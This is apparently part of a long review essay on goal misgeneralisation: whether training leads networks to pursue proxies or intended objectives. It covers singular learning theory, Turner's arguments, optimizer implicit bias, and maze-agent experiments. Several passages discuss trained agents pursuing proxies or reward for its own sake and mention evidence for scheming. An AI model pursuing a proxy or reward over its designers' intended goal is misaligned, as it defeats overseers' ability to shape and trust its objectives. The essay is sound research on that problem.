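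In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, one of Elliott's co-authors, accepted much of the criticism. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalise, but agrees that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Another mathematician, Patrick Forré, objected that the coefficient already takes the parametrisation into account, and that it correctly identifies what the learner in Skalse's example would favour. Forré also pointed out that the theory does predict generalisation for Bayesian learners, whose expected error approaches λ/n as data accumulate.

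Both sides expect low coefficients to correlate with simplicity in real networks. A participant in the discussion gave one reason, using the example of a four-neuron network fitted to data generated by a three-neuron network. The spare neuron leaves some weights free to vary without changing the output, which lowers the coefficient. Data from a four-neuron network would leave no such freedom. Skalse accepts that an argument of this kind might work, but says it needs assumptions about neural networks and the world that the general theorems don't provide.

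This criticism applies to the choice between proxy and intended objectives. The theorem does not imply that "go to the corner" is simpler than "go to the cheese". Elliott and colleagues learned that it is simpler by training the network and estimating the coefficients. To predict this before training, a designer would need to calculate the coefficients from the architecture and the task, and exact results of that kind exist only for much simpler networks.

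### Enough data for the formula

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theory is exact when the number of parameters stays fixed and the amount of data grows without limit, but real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. He argues that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

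He adds that the flat directions in the theory are fragile. Suppose the regret is w⁴ plus a millionth of w². Very close to zero the w² term is larger, so the true coefficient is 1/2. But this happens only when regret is around a trillionth or less. At any scale we could measure, the regret looks like w⁴ and the estimate would be near 1/4. That estimate describes the curve well at that scale, but it isn't the quantity in the theorem. The noise in the mouse experiment raised regret by as much as 0.33, which is far from the limit of vanishing c that defines the coefficient.

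Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory's predictions fail even for Bayesian learning. In one, a network learns modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Its free energy depends on a statistical pattern spread across many neurons rather than on the shape of a single dip. In the other, a model approximates a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The large matrix has many small but nonzero components, and treating them as zero so that the theory applies gives the wrong relationship between free energy and the amount of data.

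Vaintrob still thinks the estimated coefficients are useful for studying networks, including for telling whether a network doing modular addition has learned a general method or memorised its examples. He would describe them in physical terms, as something like a heat capacity, without assuming that the theory explains them. On this reading, the staircases in the mouse experiment could be a real regularity even if the theorem doesn't explain them. Murfet responds to the general worry by saying that only experiments can settle how much data the formula needs. He says it has worked surprisingly well in small models with fairly little data, but whether it remains useful for large language models is open.

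### From the idealised learner to the real one

The theorem also applies only if no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. Deterministic environments such as the grid meet this condition, provided the network can represent an optimal policy. Environments with randomness may violate it. For example, if the best policy returns 2 or 0 with equal probability, its expected return is 1, which an episode that returns 2 exceeds.

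The formula also needs an extra condition at local minima of regret that aren't global minima. The "up or left" and corner-seeking policies aren't optimal, so any local minima they occupy are of this kind. Elliott and colleagues say that the condition must be verified there, so their derivation of the critical sample size depends on it for both policies, which are used to illustrate the derivation. A version of the formula that uses the true regret, instead of an estimate from episodes, doesn't need the condition.

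With little data, the terms the formula leaves out can decide the result. A prior that strongly favours the region around one policy can delay or prevent a switch to another. The random initial weights of a real network act something like a prior, so changing how developers set them might alter which proxy appears or how long it lasts.

The estimated coefficient also fell gradually late in the cheese-seeking stage, when the mouse's behaviour had almost stopped changing. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training moving to a simpler representation of the same policy. That fits a preference for low coefficients, but it means that the complexity of a policy can change within a single run. A comparison between a proxy and the intended objective could therefore give different results at different points in training.

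The largest gap is still that Elliott and colleagues do not prove the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The idealised Bayesian learner compares all the regions of weights at once, however far apart they are, and its posterior does not depend on the order of the recorded episodes. Gradient descent has a single setting of the weights at any moment and changes it in small steps. Even if cheese-seeking has become the more probable policy for the idealised learner, a real network can learn it only if those steps lead there from its current policy.

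## The view that the course of training decides

In reinforcement learning, each step of gradient descent depends on what the agent has just done. Alex Turner, who now rejects using his own theorem about rearranged rewards as evidence for scheming, argues that such details of training determine what a network comes to pursue. In his view, the claim that "training selects for reward" predicts little without an account of how the agent explores, how the update rule works and how long training lasts.

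He compares reasoning from selection to the reasoning of a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows almost nothing about animals. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because a wolf with one would have an enormous advantage over other wolves. No series of mutations leads to a rifle, but the gunsmith can't discover that by thinking about fitness alone.

### What the updates act on

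Turner imagines a glitch in the strategy game StarCraft that gives a million points to a player who performs one exact sequence of 300 actions. The policy that exploits the glitch earns by far the most reward, but training updates an agent only on games it has played. Even an agent with a 90% chance of picking the right action at every step would complete the sequence only about once in 50 trillion attempts, and until it did, the glitch would have no effect on its weights.

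Longer training may not help, because agents often explore less as they settle on a strategy that works. If the chance of finding the glitch is 1% in the first round of training and halves in every later round, the chance of ever finding it stays below 2%.

The update rule matters too. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, worth 1 and 10, and starts with a 99.9% chance of pulling the first. It will probably pull the first lever a hundred times in a row. Under the simplest form of REINFORCE, the algorithm used in the mouse experiment, each of those pulls earns a reward and so makes the agent more likely to pull the first lever again. A common variant subtracts the average reward before updating, so the same pulls barely change that likelihood. Both are meant to increase expected reward, but after a hundred pulls they leave the agent with different chances of ever trying the better lever.

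Turner adds that trained agents routinely miss available reward. They die in video games, and the chess program AlphaZero presumably doesn't play perfectly. This limits where theorems about approximately optimal policies apply. For example, they don't cover a StarCraft agent that never finds the glitch, because its score is about a million points below the best possible.

Turner also objects that several objectives always fit the same rewards. Training that selects for human approval selects equally for an objective that combines human approval until next year with some odd goal about cheese-making. He thinks it's reasonable to reply that the second objective is more complex, but that reply is already an argument about the learner.

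### The answer from selection

People who reason from selection reply that trained systems usually keep doing well when circumstances change moderately. An agent trained on an Atari game still scores well from a new starting position, and image classifiers recognise pictures they have never seen. They argue that an agent trained on a reward will therefore plausibly keep pursuing that reward, or at least something that closely tracked it in training. On this account, the CoinRun agent is a success for selection, because "go right" is a sensible extension of the training reward and an agent with random weights would almost never have pursued it.

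Turner agrees that a trained agent will tend to earn more reward in new situations than a random one. He considers this a weak, correlational claim, and it doesn't help determine whether the agent has learned to "go right" or "get the coin".

Turner accepts that selection can work without knowledge of what causes a trait, if candidates visibly vary in that trait and the selector can choose among them by it. But designers can't observe how a policy behaves in situations that training leaves out. Turner compares them to someone hiring a dog-sitter. The employer can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but this helps only slightly against those who steal when left alone, and only because some people do both.

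This view still allows that reward influences what an agent wants. Turner has estimated a roughly 2% to 5% chance that agents will decide mainly on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they will care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. The two sides therefore agree that reward shapes objectives but disagree about how much anyone can predict from the reward alone.

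### Two optimizers, two solutions

Turner's examples show that selection arguments leave out relevant facts, but they don't show that the update rule changes which objective a system learns when every candidate fits the training perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that the update rule can have this effect for simple classifiers.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total determines its answer. The data are separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, in which case infinitely many other sets do too. Training usually minimises the logistic loss, which gets closer to zero as the totals move further in the right direction but never reaches it. The weights therefore keep growing, but the classifier's answers depend only on their proportions.

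In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent, with small enough steps and from any starting weights, tends towards the proportions between weights that give the largest margin. The margin is the score of the worst-classified training example divided by the Euclidean norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The loss has no term for the margin, so this preference is an implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the update rule.

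This bias arises because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score rises. If two examples score 10 and 12, the first pulls about 7 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the first pulls about 55 times as hard. Eventually only the lowest-scoring examples matter, and the weights grow in whatever direction raises those scores until the starting weights are negligible.

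Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to any way of measuring the size of a step. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. This is steepest descent when the size of a step is the largest change to any single weight (the max norm). Sign descent therefore tends towards the largest margin for a given bound on the biggest weight.

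Suppose every positive training example has a proxy feature of size 2 and three intended features of size 1, giving the input (2, 1, 1, 1). Every negative example has the opposite input, (−2, −1, −1, −1). Both solutions in the table are scaled to score 1 on a positive example, so the one with the smaller weights has the larger margin.

| Optimizer | Weights | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Score when the proxy is reversed |
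|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1, 1, 1)/7 | 0.378 | 0.286 | −1/7 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, 1, 1)/5 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1/5 |

Each solution is better than the other by its own optimizer's measure. Reversing the proxy, which changes the input to (−2, 1, 1, 1), shows what each classifier has learned. Under gradient descent, the proxy contributes −4/7 and the intended features contribute 3/7, so the score is −1/7 and the classifier follows the proxy. Under sign descent, the proxy contributes −2/5 and the intended features contribute 3/5, so the score is 1/5 and the classifier follows the intended features.

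Under gradient descent, the proxy's size matters in two ways, because a feature of size 2 acquires twice the weight of a feature of size 1 and also has twice the effect on the total at any given weight. The two classifiers have the same architecture, data and loss, and both are always right in training. A theory that leaves out the update rule, like the one about the idealised Bayesian learner, must therefore make the same prediction for both.

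Sign descent isn't generally safer than gradient descent. If the feature of size 2 were the intended one and the other three were proxies that reversed together, gradient descent would score 1/7 and follow the intended feature, while sign descent would score −1/5 and follow the proxies. Which features each optimizer follows depends on their sizes and number, not on which ones the designers intended.

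Designers could remove the ambiguity by training on some positive examples with the proxy reversed. Both optimizers would then tend towards weights of (0, 1, 1, 1)/3, with zero weight on the proxy. The rarity of these examples wouldn't change that limit, because the margin depends only on the worst-classified example, but it can matter a great deal earlier in training. With 99 ordinary examples for every reversed one, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives weights in the proportions (196, 100, 100, 100), which misclassify the reversed example. Further training corrects the mistake, but Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the final proportions typically shrinks only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps could take about a million steps.

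### One optimizer that changes its preference

Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This makes the steps more similar in size, so Adam often behaves like sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, in linear classification, Adam tends towards the classifier with the largest max-norm margin.

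That result leaves out ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) included it in their analysis, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. At first the gradients are much larger than ε, and the steps resemble sign descent. As the classifier fits its examples better, the gradients shrink until ε dominates the divisor. The steps then become proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent, and the classifier eventually moves towards the largest Euclidean margin.

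The steps change long before the classifier does, because the weights are already large by then and each new step barely changes their direction. If the step size shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the change in the steps comes after a number of steps that grows as the square of log(1/ε). That is about 340 steps for the usual ε of 10<sup>−8</sup>, ignoring constant factors. The number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin grows much faster, as a power of 1/ε.

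If the example with four features meets the theorem's conditions, a single run of Adam would give both answers. The classifier would first have nearly equal weights and follow the intended features when the proxy was reversed. Much later, the proxy's weight would exceed 1.5 times each of the others, and the classifier would follow the proxy instead. It would classify every training example correctly throughout. With other data the late change could be an improvement, and Fan and Szepesvári connect it to "grokking", in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training set.

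The number of examples per step, or batch size, can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam tends towards the largest Euclidean margin when it processes one example at a time and the largest max-norm margin when it processes them all together. A version of sign descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients before taking their signs, tends towards the largest max-norm margin at any batch size.

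### How far the proofs reach

Most results for deep networks concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by z multiplies the output by z<sup>L</sup>, where L is usually the number of layers. Networks built from simple threshold-like units called ReLUs are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, the constants that each unit normally adds to its input.

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) studied the steepest-descent family on such networks, with infinitely small steps. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, a version of the margin that depends on the optimizer starts to increase. Any proportions that the weights eventually approach satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for maximizing this margin. For problems with constraints, these conditions are the equivalent of requiring a slope of zero. The best solution normally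 meets them, but worse ones can too.

The result is therefore weaker than the linear one. It narrows down where training can end, but a deep network may have many solutions that qualify. The margin also depends on the size of the weights in every layer, so it is much harder to work out which features of the input the preferred solution uses.

Whether Adam has a fixed preference at all depends on how the learning rate, the overall size of the steps, changes over time. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed learning rates proportional to t<sup>α</sup>, where t is time, and set ε to zero. In a three-layer network, Adam tends towards the max-norm margin if the learning rate falls quickly, with α below about −0.67. For α between −0.67 and −0.17, they could prove this only under an extra condition on the gradients.

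The result changes above −0.17, a range that includes a constant learning rate. Gronich and Vardi studied deep linear networks, which stack linear layers with nothing between them. They proved that no squared norm describes Adam's bias across all its runs. For networks with one unit per layer, they also ruled out every other fixed measure of the weights, except trivial ones that treat all weights alike. Large gradients early in training permanently set the relative sizes of the weights' steps. With a suitable dataset of two examples, changing only the starting weights could move the final proportions continuously across a wide range.

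This is about the clearest proof available that the course of training can decide the outcome. Every run uses the same data, architecture, loss and optimizer and ends at zero loss, yet the solutions differ. But Gronich and Vardi also proved that each run approaches a solution that meets the conditions for the largest margin under its own weighted version of the Euclidean norm. The early gradients set the weighting, so someone who had recorded them could predict a good deal about where the run would end. Gunasekar and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the starting point and step size in AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, even for linear classifiers.

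Gronich and Vardi tested their theory on three-layer ReLU networks that sorted 1,024 images of handwritten digits into odd and even. As predicted, the fastest-falling learning rate produced the largest max-norm margin, and constant or nearly constant rates produced small ones. In one experiment they trained until the loss reached 10<sup>−20</sup>, far lower than developers normally aim for.

Many networks in use aren't homogeneous. The proofs also assume that the network ends up fitting every example, and they describe what happens as training continues indefinitely. The theorems cover classification with a fixed set of examples, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent changes its own data by acting. They show that the update rule can determine whether a system follows a proxy, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does so in ordinary networks.

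### Maze agents with different histories

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history could predict what it would pursue in new environments. They trained agents to navigate mazes on an 8-by-8 grid towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

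In the basic version, the maze contained only the goal, so an agent could earn full reward by seeking crosses, red things or any object. Other versions added a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents. They tested each one in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object, if either, it reached first in each of 100 episodes.

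The agents could have behaved erratically in these tests, since the basic training never made them choose between two objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of the predictions about which object the agent would reach more often were correct. This gives some support to treating an agent's objective as a single thing that carries over between situations, although the evidence concerns only behaviour and simple objects.

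Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest of the trained features. But an agent trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained on a yellow diagonal line, had also favoured colour. Neither a general rule that networks prefer shape nor one that they prefer colour would fit all these results.

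The first stage of training had lasting effects. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents as a group.

Earlier preferences also interfered with learning new ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Its preference for red already led it to the new goal, so training did less to strengthen a preference for crosses. Psychologists have long observed that animals, similarly, learn little about a new signal if an old one already predicts food.

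### Deriving what an agent will value

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape. It simulates training on those ten numbers. Each object has a value, v, equal to the sum of the values of its features:

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here w is the list of hidden numbers, φ marks which features the object has, and S contains the saliencies, which control how readily the agent learns to value each feature. The agent reaches the goal, instead of wandering until the episode ends, with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is one half when v is zero and approaches 1 as v grows.

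The simulated training raises this probability, plus a bonus for randomness with weight τ. The bonus stands for the fact that real agents don't pursue their goals perfectly. Without a distractor, the direction of each update is

$$\nabla J = (1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\,S^{T}\phi$$

where J is the quantity that training increases. Everything in front of Sᵀφ is a single number, so each update moves w along the same line. The updates stop when 1 − τv is zero, which happens when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The final hidden numbers must therefore be the starting ones, w₀, plus some multiple of Sᵀφ that brings the goal to this target value. Solving for the multiple gives

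$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the target value minus the goal's current value. Geometrically, the formula is a projection. Of all the hidden numbers that would give the goal its target value, it yields those closest to where the agent started.

Suppose shape has saliency 2, colour has saliency 1, the target value is 5, and an untrained agent's hidden numbers are all zero. For a red diamond, Sᵀφ is (2, 1), and its squared length is 5. The shortfall is also 5, so the multiple is 1 and the hidden numbers become 2 for diamond and 1 for red. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives values of 4 for diamond and 1 for red, so saliency counts twice, as the size of the proxy feature did under gradient descent.

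Next, the agent trains on a red cross. Red supplies 1 of the required 5, so the shortfall is 4 and the multiple is 0.8. The hidden number for cross rises from 0 to 1.6, and the one for red from 1 to 1.8. The table compares the resulting values with those from other histories.

| Training | Value of diamond | Value of cross | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
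| Red cross, then red diamond | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Both goals at once | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The simplified calculation reproduces the effects Brown and Young observed. The value of diamond survives the second stage, red becomes stronger, and cross is weaker than it would have been alone. The agent in the second row would prefer its old goal, with a value of 5.8, to its current one, with a value of 5.

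Order matters in this calculation only because the two goals share a feature. If the first goal were a blue diamond, the red cross would start from zero, and both shapes would end at 4 in either order. In Brown and Young's real agents, too, order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

An earlier result by Gunasekar and colleagues helps explain why the effects of early training persist in a model like this. With a squared loss, which a classifier can reduce exactly to zero with finite weights, gradient descent goes to the solution closest to its starting point and stops there, so the final weights still depend on where training began. With the logistic loss, the weights grow forever and the influence of the starting point fades. Whether early training has a lasting influence can therefore depend on whether finite weights can minimize the later objective.

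The full model lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its saliencies to the agents' behaviour, using 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together. When they fitted these numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance. This is some evidence that preferences can be predicted even when they depend on training history.

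### How much the order matters

Brown and Young also tested a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages, and it did almost as well. Its average prediction error was 0.1534, compared with 0.1513 for the full model and 0.3679 for uniform guessing. The full model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, and the version without order did so in 87.1%. When they held out a quarter of the training histories for testing, the two versions' errors differed by less than the standard error of either.

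A version that considered only the last stage did much worse, with an error of 0.2041. So it was important to know every goal an agent had trained on, but knowing their order added very little on average. The worked example suggests why, since training on both goals at once gives values within 0.7 of those from either order, while leaving out the first goal changes the value of diamond from 4 to 0.

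The average may understate the effect of order where it exists, because order can't matter for agents with a single stage and hardly mattered for goals with nothing in common. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature. The full model also had a clearer advantage when Brown and Young fitted it to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage ones, with an error of 0.1851 against 0.2018. They suggest their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

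Early preferences may also have persisted in the basic mazes simply because the second-stage maze contained no blue diamonds, so a preference for them did not reduce reward. Going right in the original CoinRun levels did not reduce reward either. A second stage with blue diamonds as distractors would be a harder test of whether an early objective survives when pursuing it reduces reward. The second stage of training a language model may resemble either case, depending on what its data cover.

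All 298 agents had the same kind of small convolutional network and learned by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization. Brown and Young expect the preference for shape to reflect that architecture. They trained each agent only once, from a single random seed, and argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. Their argument is reasonable for the average effects. But the strongest version of the view discussed here is that an accident early in training can lead two otherwise identical runs to different objectives. Testing that would require training several agents with the same history and comparing what they pursue.

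## Does the optimizer change which solution is found?

Gradient descent and sign descent can fit the same data perfectly while relying on different features, but the clearest proofs are for linear classifiers. In an ordinary neural network, the architecture might restrict the solutions so tightly that the choice of optimizer hardly matters. Researchers test this by changing the optimizer, or by not using gradient descent at all, while keeping the architecture, training data and loss the same.

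Many of these experiments measure accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data. To learn about proxies, researchers need inputs on which the cues conflict, such as the CoinRun levels where the coin was moved.

### Networks found without gradient descent

Each setting of a network's weights produces a function from inputs to outputs, and many settings produce the same function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this relation the parameter-function map. They argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that weights drawn at random, before any training, tend to produce simple functions. This applies the idea of weighting by parameter-space volume to functions instead of objectives.

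If training found functions roughly in proportion to their volume, the optimizer would have little effect on which solution is found. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). They trained several standard networks on standard datasets to zero error many times and estimated how often training ended at each function. They then compared these frequencies with the probabilities a Bayesian learner would assign to the same functions after seeing the same data.

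A tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the Bayesian probability, and SGD usually found functions from that fraction. Within that fraction, a function's Bayesian probability also correlated well with the probability that SGD would find it. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias, and they treated the remaining differences between optimizers as second-order effects. Carlsmith points out that if they are right, training would favour simple functions even before it began to optimize for reward, though he says he hasn't looked into the evidence in depth.

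Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, dispensed with gradients. Their simplest method, "guess and check", draws random weights until a network happens to classify every training example correctly. They also used searches that try out changes to the weights and keep the ones that help. Their conference slides show the range of tasks:

- guess and check on 16 images from two classes of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits
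- two kinds of gradient-free search on 100 to 1,000 images from all ten classes of MNIST, and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs
- one of those searches on a larger network that had only five examples of each class.

With so little data, the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The researchers concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer. This idea became known as the volume hypothesis because it implies that solutions that generalise well fill most of the volume of weight space that fits the data.

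An earlier comparison, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020), trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and two others. With all 13, the network generalised far better than a linear model, but that is a weak baseline. The researchers acknowledged that results differed between optimizers.

### Giving gradient descent a fair start

Peleg and Hein (2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*) repeated the comparison between SGD and guess and check and found a flaw in the original. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly from between −1 and 1 instead of using the usual scaling, which keeps a network's initial outputs moderate.

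Guess and check is unaffected by the size of the weights, because these networks are homogeneous and scaling up a layer doesn't change how they classify any image. Weight size matters a great deal for gradient descent, because the gradient from each example shrinks as the example's score rises. With large starting weights, SGD almost stopped learning once it had classified the training images correctly, even if only narrowly.

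Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With properly scaled weights, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all 16 images, yet further training improved nearly all of them on new images. Networks that do as well on new images as SGD's must therefore fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

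The architecture and SGD both contribute a lot to accuracy, and which contributes more depends on the measure. Guessing would score about 50%. Random networks that fit the images score about 33 percentage points higher, and SGD adds another 13.5. In terms of errors, random networks cut the rate from 50% to 17.2%, a factor of 2.9, and SGD cuts it to 3.7%, a further factor of 4.6.

Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but widening made almost no difference with guess and check, so the improvement came from the optimizer. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess and check, and either worse or no differently with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

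They couldn't test larger sets because random search would take too much computation. Labels assigned by coin toss would fit 16 images once in 65,536 attempts, and each additional image would double the number of attempts needed. Mingard and colleagues avoid this limit by using an approximation, but Peleg and Hein object that it assumes infinitely wide networks and so doesn't apply to practical ones.

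### Why a random network generalises at all

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have since proved that random networks can generalise under fairly broad conditions. They consider a network with D layers of W neurons and draw its weights uniformly from all settings within fixed bounds that fit n training examples. They assume that a smaller network, with d layers of w neurons, could also explain the data.

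The large network can contain the small one. In each layer, w neurons reproduce the small network, and the others can have almost any weights as long as their connections to those w neurons have zero weight. This restricts only the weights that lead into the w neurons, roughly wWD of the W²D weights. If W is 1,000 and w is 10, that is about 1%.

Suppose each restricted weight has to fall within a fraction 1/q of its range. The networks that contain the small one then fill at least about q<sup>−wWD</sup> of the whole volume. A network that is wrong on a share r of inputs, by contrast, fits n random examples with a probability of about e<sup>−rn</sup>. The good networks outweigh these bad ones once rn exceeds wWD log q, so a random network that fits the data should usually have an error rate no higher than about

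$$r \approx \frac{w\,W\,D\,\log q}{n}$$

The theorem has this form, with an extra constant and a term for the chance of an unlucky draw. In general, log q grows with the depth of the small network, because errors in the weights can build up from layer to layer. The bound depends on the smallest network that explains the data, which nobody has to know in advance. Madhow and Wang prove a similar result when an adversary corrupts some of the labels, but the error rate then rises with the number of corrupted labels.

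This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's results, since a random network can generalise well and a trained one can still generalise better. It also doesn't determine which proxy a network follows. Madhow and Wang measure errors on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If two rules agree on every input in that distribution, like "go right" and "get the coin" in the original CoinRun levels, a network can follow either without error. The theorem would show that a random network would behave well in such levels, but not what it would do if the coin were moved.

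### When two cues disagree

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD and Adam on tasks that contained both an intended cue and a simpler, spurious one. In the task closest to CoinRun, a two-layer network had to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. In training, every 0 had a small red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one, so either the digit or the patch was enough to label every image correctly. The researchers swapped the colours for the test.

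In their other tasks, the intended cue always matched the label and the spurious one usually did. One task used images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The photograph determined the label, and the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. Another task used strings of 50 bits, where the intended rule combined eight of the bits and the spurious rule used one.

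| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and coloured patch | Accuracy with the colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Photograph and digit | Accuracy on the worst combination of the two | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Binary inputs | Test accuracy | 89.58% | 97.87% |

The first row is direct evidence that the optimizer can affect the choice between two cues that predict equally well. Adam's network used the digit more, though neither network relied on one cue alone. In the second task, both networks did badly when the cues conflicted, and SGD's network almost always got the worst combination wrong. The reported margins, ±0.38 points for SGD and ±3.15 for Adam, are small compared with the gap between the two networks.

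Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of these networks on data in which all combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 71.04% for SGD and 84.66% for Adam. SGD's network had therefore represented much of what it needed to recognise the vehicles, which were the intended cue, even though its output had depended on the digit, which was the proxy.

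These results suggest that Adam is the safer choice, but Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found cases where SGD does better. Muon is a newer optimizer that has become popular because it trains language models quickly. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a combination of patterns, some stronger than others, and rescales them all to the same strength, whereas in plain gradient descent the strongest patterns dominate.

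In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, the time gradient descent needs to learn a pattern of strength s is proportional to 1/s. For a simplified form of Muon, it is proportional to √s. If one pattern has strength 4 and another has strength 1, gradient descent learns the strong pattern in a quarter of the time it needs for the weak one. The simplified Muon learns both at the same speed and finishes the weak one in half the time, because there is less to learn. Stopping gradient descent early could therefore leave a network with only the strong pattern, whereas the simplified Muon would already have learned part or all of both.

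To test this in a convolutional network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit. The digit's shape and the pixel's position predicted the label equally well. At test time, they put the pixel in the position for the preceding digit, so that the two cues always disagreed.

After training on the same images, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. If the digit is the intended cue, only Muon's network favored the proxy. But with a brighter pixel, Muon's network did better than SGD's on images without the pixel.

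That last comparison used each network's best accuracy at any point in training. Designers who had only images in which the cues agreed couldn't identify that point. The comparison of preferences at the end of training doesn't have this problem.

The two papers agree more than they first appear to, because SGD tends to learn the dominant cue first. That cue was the spurious one in Vasudeva and colleagues' tasks, but it was the digit when the pixel was faint. The linear example with four features illustrates the same point.

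Researchers call SGD's tendency a simplicity bias, but it doesn't match every ordinary meaning of "simple". A rule that reads the position of one pixel is much shorter to describe than a rule that recognises handwriting, yet the network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting until the pixel became bright enough. Predicting the proxy from description length would have given the right answer for Muon but the wrong one for SGD. Predicting SGD's choice would have required knowing how salient each cue was for that network.

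### One rule or several

The optimizer can also affect whether a network learns one general rule or a separate rule for each situation. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input and seven output channels. Each input channel had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and each number always had to produce the same output pattern. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs of channels.

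The networks trained with SGD and the simplified Muon both learned the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the correct outputs for unseen pairs, because it had learned one internal representation that worked for every channel. The Muon network had memorised the pairs separately and did poorly on new ones.

They found something similar in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. Training included steps of 1, −1, 2, 3 and −3, but not −2. After training with SGD, the network handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did badly on steps of −2. Presenting the training data in a planned order didn't help Muon, but training the weights in a planned order did. This supports the view that the course of training matters, since the amount of training data wasn't the obstacle.

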